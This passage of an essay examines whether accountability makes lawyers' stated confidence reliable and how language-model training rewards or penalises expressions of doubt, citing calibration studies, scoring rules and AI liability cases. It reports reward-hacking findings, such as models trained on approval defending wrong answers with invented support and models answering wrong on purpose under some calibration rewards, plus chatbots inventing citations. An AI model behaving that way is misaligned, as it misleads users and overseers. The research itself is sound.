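Suppose a user asks 100 legal questions, and 20 of the answers are open to serious doubt. If a general disclaimer appears under all 100, the user still knows only that any given answer has a one-in-five chance of being doubtful. Now suppose the model adds a specific caveat to 16 of the 20 doubtful answers and, by mistake, to 8 of the other 80. Two-thirds of the 24 caveats are justified, and a user who checks only those 24 answers instead of all 100 finds 16 of the 20 doubtful ones.

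However, the user will come to trust the 76 answers without a caveat, and 4 of those are doubtful. A missing caveat does more harm when readers have learned to expect one, just as a plain statement does more harm when they assume the speaker has checked it. Developers should therefore measure how often a model omits a needed caveat as well as how often it adds a needless one.

A spoken caveat can also be shorter when the details are in writing. On an earnings call, US law lets an executive give a brief spoken warning and refer listeners to a written document for the rest. A voice assistant could do something similar, but it should say aloud the one fact that would change the listener's decision. It could tell the Utah wife, "No Utah appeals court has decided this, and you could get nothing," and show the basketball ruling on the screen.

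In one earlier experiment that Teigen and Juanchich cite, when a source expressed doubt about a figure in words, people trusted the figure less but did not trust the source less. People should respond the same way to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. The result is reassuring for developers who still worry that doubt makes a product look weak, since people often treat confidence as a sign of competence.

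None of these experiments shows what people do when offered a settlement. A researcher could give participants one of the four answers, for either Utah or Indiana, and a realistic settlement offer to accept or refuse. A good caveat should change decisions for Utah, where the law is unsettled, and have little effect for Indiana. If participants skipped the fourth answer's caveat as often as the standard disclaimer, the objection would be much stronger than it seems now.

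## Whether accountability makes advisers hedge well

If a lawyer carelessly tells the Utah wife that the options are hers, she can sue, and the authorities that regulate lawyers can take away the lawyer's licence. A language model that gives her the same answer has no licence to lose. The main objection to borrowing legal rules for models starts from this difference:

1. Lawyers hedge because they have to answer for their errors.
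2. Having to answer for errors makes their stated confidence reliable.
3. Language models don't answer for anything.
4. So rules about hedging that work for lawyers won't work for models.

The argument assumes both that fear of being held accountable makes lawyers hedge and that it makes them hedge in the right places. If lawyers hedge mainly from training and habit, a model might learn the habit without the fear. If fear does make them hedge, but in the wrong places, then the fear that models lack wasn't making lawyers reliable. In that case lawyers' percentages would also be a poor guide for models to copy, although a client could still check a ruling her lawyer named, whatever the lawyer's motive for naming it.

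Malpractice cases such as *Williams v. Ely* give lawyers a reason to warn clients, so the claim that accountability motivates advisers to hedge is at least partly true. But these cases can't show how often lawyers' confidence is justified. The evidence on that comes from psychology experiments and lawyers' predictions about their own cases.

### When people expect to explain themselves

In most of these experiments, accountability means that participants expect to justify their views to someone. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the stranger's answers to 16 more. One group knew their responses would be anonymous. Another learned before seeing the stranger's answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned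 this only after seeing them. The group that knew beforehand made more accurate predictions than the other two groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

The timing of accountability probably matters because it changes how people read the evidence. People who expect questions from an audience whose opinions they don't know tend to look for objections while they are still forming a view. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) call this "preemptive self-criticism" in *Accountability*. People who have already formed a view are more likely to defend it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said it helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

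Lawyers only partly meet these conditions. They know from the start that a client might sue, so they meet the condition on timing. But they usually know what the client hopes to hear, and a lawyer who has called a case strong for two years is under pressure to keep saying so.

What the audience judges also matters. People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) credits process accountability with better-calibrated probabilities, citing experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). One proposed explanation is that people think less rigidly when a defensible method will protect them from blame for bad luck. Another is that a demand for accuracy gives no guidance on how to achieve it.

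Malpractice law mostly uses a process standard, as judgmental immunity shows. In principle, lawyers therefore face the kind of accountability that has worked best in experiments.

The laboratory results are mixed, though. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016, some of which disagree. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, found that process accountability had an advantage for simple judgments but not for complex ones, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Legal questions are often of the complex kind. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports the finding stated in its title. Ruscio, in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, had 112 people make clinical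 predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. That is still useful for hedging, because advisers whose predictions don't become more accurate may still get better at stating how sure they should be.

Patil and colleagues point to a limit that matters more for law firms. Participants in these experiments usually don't know what the evaluators consider a good method, so their safest course is to think about the problem from every side, whereas employees often do know. If a firm's reviewers look for a paragraph on risks, a lawyer can satisfy them by writing one, even if it names the wrong risk.

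Accountability can also produce hedges that the evidence doesn't justify. Tetlock and Boettger asked Berkeley undergraduates to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, for example that he played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Earlier researchers had found that such details pull predictions towards the average, and here the effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions.

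The accountable participants also responded more strongly when the extra facts did bear on Robert's grades, so they weren't simply playing safe. They used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it mattered. A conscientious lawyer could make the same mistake by lowering a well-founded estimate from 90% to 70% after reading many weak contrary cases.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

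If accountability made lawyers' confidence reliable, their forecasts should match their results. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, followed 481 American lawyers, each with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of doing at least that well. Their estimates averaged 64%, but they succeeded in 57% of the cases.

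A seven-point gap isn't enormous, and it is close to the nine-point average gap that Michael and colleagues found in language models, though the tasks are too different to rank lawyers against models. The errors were larger among the least and most confident lawyers. Those who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less averaged 27% and succeeded 48% of the time. Those who said 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. A client who hears "90%" from such a lawyer would do better to plan on 70%. From the least to the most confident group, stated confidence rose by about 60 points, but the success rate rose by only 22.

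As with the models' guesses about lifespans, noise in the estimates could explain some of this pattern, but not why the average was too high.

Experience didn't reduce lawyers' overconfidence. Those with up to ten years in practice gave themselves a 65% chance of meeting their goals, on average, and met them 57% of the time. For those with more than ten years, the figures were 63% and 55%. One reason may be that lawyers didn't notice their mistakes, and so saw no need to correct their forecasts. When the researchers called back after the cases ended, they asked the lawyers whether they had met their goals but didn't remind them what the goals were. About 66% said they had, nine percentage points more than the share who had met their original goals. Of the 208 lawyers who had fallen short, two-thirds were pleased with the result.

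An earlier Dutch study found that criminal lawyers who specialised, measured by how many cases a year they handled in one field, were better calibrated than general practitioners. This gives some support to the idea that frequent feedback on similar cases improves calibration, even though years of practice don't.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried a remedy. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail and then give an estimate. This group's average confidence was 64.3%, the same as everyone else's, and its high estimates were just as inflated. Eighteen of them couldn't or wouldn't give a reason. The others mostly cited the facts of the case, unpredictable judges and juries, or witnesses. Only about 3% of the reasons concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side.

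Differences between kinds of lawyer also seem to conflict with the idea that facing consequences makes people well calibrated. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both expected to succeed 65% of the time, but defendants' lawyers succeeded 63% of the time and plaintiffs' lawyers only 52%. Yet American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so an overconfident forecast costs them their own money. This evidence is only suggestive, because plaintiffs' lawyers may choose different cases or set more ambitious goals.

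The study only partly answers the objection, because the lawyers gave their estimates to researchers, under code names for the cases, and nobody was going to hold them to the numbers. It tests whether a career spent answering for errors makes someone well calibrated, and the answer appears to be no. It doesn't test what the same lawyers would write in a signed letter to a client, where they might be more careful or might sound even surer in order to keep the client. The researchers also lost 39% of the cases from their first survey because trials were postponed, and those cases may have been unusual.

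Judges answer for their errors in public, because a higher court can reverse them in a written opinion. Yet *Optimistic Overconfidence* cites a survey in which nearly 90% of magistrate judges, a junior rank in the US federal courts, thought they had a lower reversal rate than most of their peers. At most half of them can be right. This is weaker evidence than the lawyers' forecasts, since a judge can be wrong about that ranking and still know which of their rulings are more likely to be reversed.

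Lawyers' overconfidence may begin before they practise law, and practice doesn't seem to cure it. *Optimistic Overconfidence* also reports a survey of 629 students starting law school in Illinois. On average, they expected to finish their first year ahead of 75% of their classmates, and their predictions had almost no relation to their grades.

### Taking a side

Lawyers are seldom neutral forecasters, because a client has usually hired them before they know much about the case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how quickly this affects their judgment. In a classroom exercise, 391 students at two leading American law schools held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Spamann randomly assigned each student to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a justice. After the argument, he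 asked them who would win.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices. The roles were assigned at random, so the 30-point difference can't come from students choosing the side they agreed with. Choosing clients they agree with might explain part of the overconfidence among practising lawyers. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, but the difference was about the same in the one semester when they had five days to prepare.

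Some students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few students saw the reminder, so it could still have a modest benefit. It also came after the students had argued their side, much as the third group in Tetlock and Kim's experiment learned too late that they would have to explain themselves.

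A more demanding exercise might work better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which the bias disappeared after participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. But those participants weren't practising lawyers, and a similar exercise failed with the 212 lawyers who listed reasons they might lose. A safer approach is to get the forecast from someone who hasn't taken a side yet, or who doesn't know which side is asking.

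Advisers also have a reason to sound surer than they are. In experiments published in 2021, the psychologist Alex Van Zant found that people giving advice expressed more overconfidence than people making the same judgments in private, and continued to do so even after recipients had punished them for it. They deliberately expressed more confidence when others would judge their competence and they would benefit from looking competent. Self-deception and a wish to help did not explain the effect.

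The advisers faced a penalty for overconfidence and didn't adjust to it, which is the most direct evidence against the claim that consequences make advisers' confidence reliable. The penalties in an experiment are small, and the risk of losing a licence might make advisers more careful. But a lawyer meets clients every week and rarely faces a malpractice claim, so lawyers are rewarded for sounding competent much more often than they are punished for being wrong.

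### Hedges that serve someone other than the reader

Even when accountability leads to more warnings, the warnings may not be better. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that unless accountability improves an intelligence analyst's ability to tell real threats from false ones, it can only change which errors the analyst makes. An analyst whose bosses punish missed threats will report more real threats and more false ones.

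The same applies to a lawyer who fears being sued for leaving out a warning. Suppose that, like the model in the earlier example, the lawyer gives 100 answers, 20 of them doubtful, and adds warnings to 16 of the doubtful answers and 8 of the sound ones. After a colleague loses a malpractice case, the lawyer adds warnings to 19 of the doubtful answers and 30 of the sound ones. Fewer clients miss a warning they needed, but the share of warnings that are justified falls from two-thirds to about 39%, and the lawyer is no better at recognising doubtful law than before.

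In lawyers' letters to auditors, the safe hedge is to say almost nothing. An auditor checking a company's accounts asks the company's lawyers how its lawsuits are likely to end. American accounting rules generally require the company to record a loss if it is probable and can be estimated, and to disclose it if it is at least reasonably possible. The American Bar Association's 1975 policy tells lawyers to predict the outcome only in the relatively few cases where it is clear. Under the policy, a loss is "probable" only if the client's chances of winning are slight, and "remote" only if the other side's chances are slight.

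Suppose a lawyer thinks a company has a 70% chance of losing one lawsuit and a 30% chance of losing another. Neither outcome is clear enough, so the lawyer gives the company's auditor the same reply about both: "I can't express an opinion." Yet the lawyer may have given the company an opinion on each the week before, to help it decide whether to settle.

Lawyers have a good reason to leave their estimate out of the letter. The company's opponent might obtain the letter and use a frank estimate against the company, and showing the estimate to an auditor could forfeit the company's right to keep it confidential. But because lawyers hedge according to who might read the letter, the auditor can't tell from the hedge how doubtful the case is. A model that learned from such letters when to abstain would do so when an answer could cause trouble, whether or not it knew the answer.

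Tax shelter opinions erred in the opposite direction. In the 1990s and early 2000s, promoters sold American taxpayers complicated schemes for avoiding tax, often with a law firm's opinion included. A buyer who reasonably believed that a scheme was more likely than not to work had a defence against penalties, so the promoter needed a lawyer who would write that it was. The lawyer could often reach that conclusion by assuming convenient facts, such as that the buyer expected to make a profit even without the tax savings.

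Readers of such an opinion could learn very little from its grade. A promoter had no use for an opinion that put the chances at 30%, so buyers saw only opinions that reached the required level. The grade was part of what the promoter was selling, and it would have been the same whether the lawyer thought the chance of success was 55% or had never seriously estimated it.

These lawyers did eventually answer for their errors. In 2007 the Texas law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist agreed to pay the US tax authorities $76 million over shelters that some of its lawyers had promoted, and it closed. But the penalty came years after the firm had collected its fees. A rule that Congress passed in 2004 looks more promising because it deals with how lawyers write opinions. Buyers of many such schemes can no longer rely on an opinion if the adviser helped to organise or sell the scheme, if the adviser's fee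 depends on the tax savings, or if the opinion rests on unreasonable assumptions.

### Fines for invented citations

When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, judges can detect the error easily and punish it quickly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the story, so few litigators can have missed it.

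Lawyers have kept filing invented citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings listed several hundred by the end of 2025. In July 2025 an Alabama federal judge, Anna Manasco, removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* for citing invented decisions and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that the number of earlier cases showed that fines and embarrassment weren't working.

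A count of cases can't show whether the fines worked. Many more lawyers were using AI in 2025 than in 2023. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold and those with invented citations grew fourfold, their share fell by 60%, and the fines may have helped. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings. The database also includes many people who represented themselves and had no law licence to lose, and it leaves out every lawyer who read about *Mata* and checked a brief before filing it.

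The cases show that some lawyers make confident, easily checked errors even when the penalty is public and almost certain once the error is found. One of the lawyers in *Mata* told the judge he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. A penalty can't make people check something they don't think could be wrong, and overconfident people, by definition, rule out error too often.

Courts also sanction only the crudest kind of false confidence, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, which a judge can check in minutes. A lawyer who writes that the law "clearly" favours a client when there is only a 55% chance that it does will almost never be penalised.

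### Judging the reasons and keeping score

The evidence supports only half of the objection. Lawyers do hedge partly because they answer for errors, but this accountability doesn't reliably make their confidence match the facts. It would be more useful to ask which kinds of accountability do.

Laboratory studies suggest that it is better to judge people on their reasons, but in one large field experiment, judging them on accuracy worked better. In a forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015, well over a thousand volunteers answered questions about world events over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers judged some volunteers only on accuracy, some only on the quality of their forecasting process, and some equally on both. The combined forecasts of the group judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for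 the group judged on both and 0.33 for the group judged on process. These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

Feedback may explain the result as much as accountability does. People judged on accuracy received a score whenever one of their questions was resolved, about three times a month. Those judged on process learned the outcomes but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the tournament ended. Their process score was also a rough measure. Half of it came from signs of effort, including the number of links in their explanations and the number of news stories they clicked on, and the other half came from ratings by other forecasters.

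People can game accountability for outcomes or for process. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts judged on outcomes can improve their scores by choosing easy questions or by describing a failed forecast as "just off on timing". Those judged on process can focus on looking rigorous. The two kinds of accountability are fairly good checks on each other, because a padded explanation doesn't improve a Brier score, and a reviewer who reads the reasons can spot someone who answers only easy questions.

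For legal advice, this suggests that someone should examine the reasons before the result is known, and someone should later compare the estimate with the result. The reviewer should be someone whose opinion the adviser can't guess. Review by like-minded colleagues may achieve little. The tax partners at Gaston Snow approved the memorandum behind the firm's advice to the Williams family, and the advice still sounded certain. The adviser's fee and standing should not depend on reaching a particular level of confidence.

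A court that hears a malpractice claim already examines the lawyer's reasons, but only in the few cases where a client has lost money and sues. Hardly anyone makes lawyers keep a record of their goals, which is why the lawyers in the American study could misremember theirs.

An observer would need about 200 finished cases to distinguish a lawyer who predicts a 64% chance of winning but wins 57% of the time from one who is perfectly calibrated. A litigator who finishes ten cases a year would need 20 years of written forecasts to detect that overconfidence, which may be another reason why experience didn't help. A firm that finishes 200 cases a year could measure its lawyers' average overconfidence within a year.

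## What could take the place of accountability in a model

Another problem with the objection to borrowing legal rules for models is that a model's answers do have consequences for it during training. A program repeatedly scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. No lawyer gets feedback that often. Unfortunately, much of this feedback has favoured firm answers, whether or not the model had good grounds for them.

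### What training has rewarded

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn this way, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. A state appeals ruling that few people have written about is more like a birthday than a spelling rule.

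Later training is supposed to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But developers compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they checked score answers this way.

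That argument is about tests, and a developer could in principle train on something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward strengthens whatever produced the good ones. They rewarded one version of their small model only for correct answers. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, this training left accuracy almost unchanged at 54% but raised the calibration error from 40 to 46 percentage points. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% sure would have the same calibration error.

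Many questions have no answer key, so developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that both raters and reward models marked down expressions of doubt. Neither favoured words that stressed certainty, though, and raters chose plain text slightly more often. The safest style for a model is therefore the flat assertion. Teigen and Juanchich found that readers often take a flat assertion as a sign that the speaker has checked.

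*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same answer. Reward models gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence among the biases still present in the best reward models. It also cites evidence that models trained on human approval learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective support, which convinced more raters but barely changed accuracy.

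Tetlock said that accountability helps only when people don't know their audience's views. Preference training breaks that condition because its purpose is to teach the model what raters like. So models are held accountable, but mostly by tests that give no credit for expressing doubt and by raters who dislike it.

### A penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose a different way of marking. Each question states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns it on average

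p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points by answering. One that is 60% sure averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

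They want developers to add these penalties to mainstream tests, such as software-repair tests, rather than write more tests specifically for hallucination. Otherwise a model tuned for dozens of ordinary leaderboards would still learn to guess. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to pick one level of caution for every use, but a model that can follow a stated threshold can answer more freely in a quiz than when advising on a settlement.

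The proposal works better for settled questions than for the Utah wife's question. If the threshold is 75%, a model that gives her a 60% chance should say only "I don't know", but if it is 50%, the model can answer "yes" without expressing doubt. Malpractice law requires neither response, because it generally penalises concealing doubt rather than being wrong, as in the Williams case. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.

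### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to the legal rule. Their model gives an answer and a probability that it is right. It gets one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the answer's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The table compares this reward with the other rules for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

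| Answer and result | Right-or-wrong grading | 75% threshold | Damani and colleagues' reward | Malpractice law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | Usually no loss to sue over |
| Firm, and wrong | 0 | −3 | −1 | May be liable for not warning |
| "60%", and right | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | Usually no loss to sue over |
| "60%", and wrong | 0 | −3 | −0.36 | Protected if the view was reasonable and researched |

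Under this reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.20 points if the model states it as certain and 0.36 if the model states the 60%. A model that states its true chance p of being right averages p² points, so it also earns more by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

The reward still deducts points when an honest forecast turns out wrong, whereas malpractice law doesn't penalize a lawyer just for being wrong. A court judges one case, so it has to separate bad luck from bad advice by asking whether the lawyer's view was reasonable. A scoring rule doesn't need that test because luck mostly evens out over thousands of answers.

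*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards like this one are averages of Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalties. One way to take such an average is to draw a threshold at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones, and count the answer only if the model's stated confidence is above it. With the right odds for each threshold, an answer given with 60% confidence counts 84% of the time, so a correct one earns 0.84 points on average, as in the table.

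They also show that if a developer drops the point for being right and rewards only calibration, the model's best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. A small model trained this way got almost no answers right on any of the four sets of questions.

A subtler version still gives a point for a right answer but doubles the calibration penalty. A model with a chance p of being right then averages p − 2p(1 − p) points. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose. On one set of reading questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Some models trained on such rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is as safe and as unhelpful as lawyers' usual reply to auditors.

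Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem. They trained their model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the passages to create real uncertainty. On similar questions, its calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 for a version rewarded only for correct answers, and the two were about equally accurate. Telling the second version to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only to 34 points.

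On unfamiliar questions the error was 21 points, compared with 46, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. A model with that error might be right 59% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. The tested model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If a model told the Utah wife in one chat that the options were 70% likely to be marital property, and in another that they were 70% likely to be her husband's alone, she could tell something was wrong without knowing any law.

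*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence directly. Before the model writes a number from 0 to 100, it has a probability for each number it might write. The method penalises each number by its Brier score, weighted by that probability. For a Llama model, the average error over five sets of questions fell from 28 to 11 points, but it was still 20 on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. A Qwen model improved less, from 38 to 29 points on average, and hardly at all on school mathematics.

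They found that models trained to give percentages also got better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when required to use the words "high", "medium" and "low", which is encouraging for graded opinions.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, and reports better calibration on unfamiliar questions than most earlier methods. A tester could compare the two statements to look for the drift towards certainty that Simon described in people deciding a case. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier training of this kind scored single answers, not whether a long task would succeed. A model that runs fifty searches and then drafts a settlement letter needs to judge how likely the whole task is to succeed.

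Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, so they are stronger evidence that the methods can work than of how well they would work in a product.

### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need someone to mark the answers. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a definite set of correct answers. They leave open whether a model that lacks information should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, notes that some questions are inherently unanswerable and that models can decline to answer them. But the Utah wife needs advice even though nobody can be sure what a judge will decide.

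A developer could split the answer to her question into two claims. A lawyer can check the first, "No Utah appeals court has decided this," today, so a developer could already train a model on claims like it, mixed with settled questions from states like Indiana. Training on the second claim, that she has a 60% chance, would require a substitute for the missing answer.

Later rulings are the obvious substitute for accountability, but most disputes never reach the court with the final say. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, studied this problem at the European Court of Human Rights. Panels of seven judges, called Chambers, decide most of its cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges and the final say. They wanted to predict how the Grand Chamber would rule on whether someone had received a fair trial. They had 191 Grand Chamber decisions,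 and 5,902 Chamber decisions that the Grand Chamber might have overturned.

They tried nine ways of using the Chamber cases. One accepted the panel's ruling as correct, another discarded the Chamber cases, and a third used the share of judges who had voted to find a violation. Of two more extreme methods, one counted a violation if even one judge had voted for it, and the other kept only the unanimous cases. Given the same facts in one case, the model predicted a 93% probability of a violation when a single vote was enough and 2% when it had trained only on unanimous rulings.

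The researchers tested on only 34 Grand Chamber cases and their models predicted poorly, so the results can't show which method is best. They do show that the choice of a substitute answer key may determine much of the model's answer. Here too, vote shares don't show how sure each judge was, even though they look like natural probabilities.

Developers could also ask several experts and use their disagreement. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational grading, Claude Haiku's calibration error was 5 points when the human annotators agreed and 21 when they split two to one. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), models had to spot laws that French judges had relied on in their decisions without citing them, and every model was worse calibrated on the cases that divided the legal experts.

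The way answers are marked may explain part of this. Suppose experts split two to one on every question, and a model always sides with the majority and states 67% confidence. If a tester marks the majority's view as right, the model has a perfect record and looks 33 points underconfident. It would be fairer to compare the 67% with the share of experts who agreed with the model's answer, though this would measure how experts divide rather than what judges will do.

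*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability of each of three possible outcomes from the record of a civil case, and treats the case as hard if the probabilities are spread out. This method needs no panel, and it can track how uncertainty changes during a lawsuit and how it relates to settlement. But an overconfident model would make a hard case look easy, so someone still has to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes.

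The most practical training set would probably combine expert disagreement, which could help identify the open questions, with the smaller number of later rulings, which could show whether a stated 60% was about right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a range of possible answers instead of only the most likely one, which suits a question with two defensible answers.

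### What developers ask for in writing

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Its first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That version ranked possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

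The ranking includes hedged answers, which Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme leaves out. Suppose a firm right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.2 and a firm wrong answer −1. These numbers are invented, but they follow the ranking. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by answering firmly and 0.4 by hedging. To score best, a model should answer firmly when its chance of being right is above 80%, hedge when it is between 20% and 80%, and abstain when it is below 20%. Different numbers would move these boundaries, and the ranking alone doesn't determine them.

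OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

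In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in substance to the old one. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same would be true of a legal rule that nobody had tested in court. The rule "warn of a significant risk" gives little guidance until a judge has to apply it to something like the family clause in Barker's trust. A developer could use court cases like this as training examples, because they include the facts, the advice and the judge's reasons for faulting it.

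Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more openly on professional standards. It suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then allow for the ways an AI differs. The standards it lists include honesty about what one did and didn't do, and about one's confidence in one's conclusions. This is close to what the US Supreme Court, in *Omnicare*, thought readers expect from a statement of opinion. The constitution also warns against needless caveats, and it doesn't treat arguing a side at a user's request as lying, so Claude can still write a firmly worded brief.

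Both documents set roughly the right standard, but a model doesn't become calibrated just because its developer asks it to. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

### Who answers in court

Even if a model can't be sued, the company behind it can. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false statement ChatGPT had produced about him. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a different lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but later produced a summary that accused Walters, who had nothing to do with that lawsuit, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon worked out that this was false and didn't publish it.

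A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI. One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, given OpenAI's standing warnings about errors and what ChatGPT had told him in that conversation. The judge also found that Walters had suffered no loss and hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.

The ruling gives general disclaimers more weight than *Barker* or the American rules on company forecasts do. If other courts followed only that part of the ruling, developers would have little legal reason to write more specific warnings. But ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open links was much more useful than the standing warning, because it gave Riehl a reason to doubt this particular summary. He also had the original documents to check it against, which most people asking about their own divorce don't have.

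In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a stricter view. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

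The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal didn't think this excused the airline, because a customer has no reason to expect one part of a company's website to be more accurate than another.

The two cases can be reconciled, because Riehl didn't believe what he read and Walters lost nothing, while Moffatt relied on an answer about the company's own prices and lost money. Later disputes may fall between these two. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, the kind of loss Walters couldn't show. In Germany that year, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded.

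None of these cases establishes whether the Utah wife could sue over bad legal advice from a general chatbot, so her lawyer would have to tell her that the law is unsettled. She isn't complaining about a false statement that damaged her reputation, and the developer isn't describing its own prices. The developer's terms of use probably also include a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

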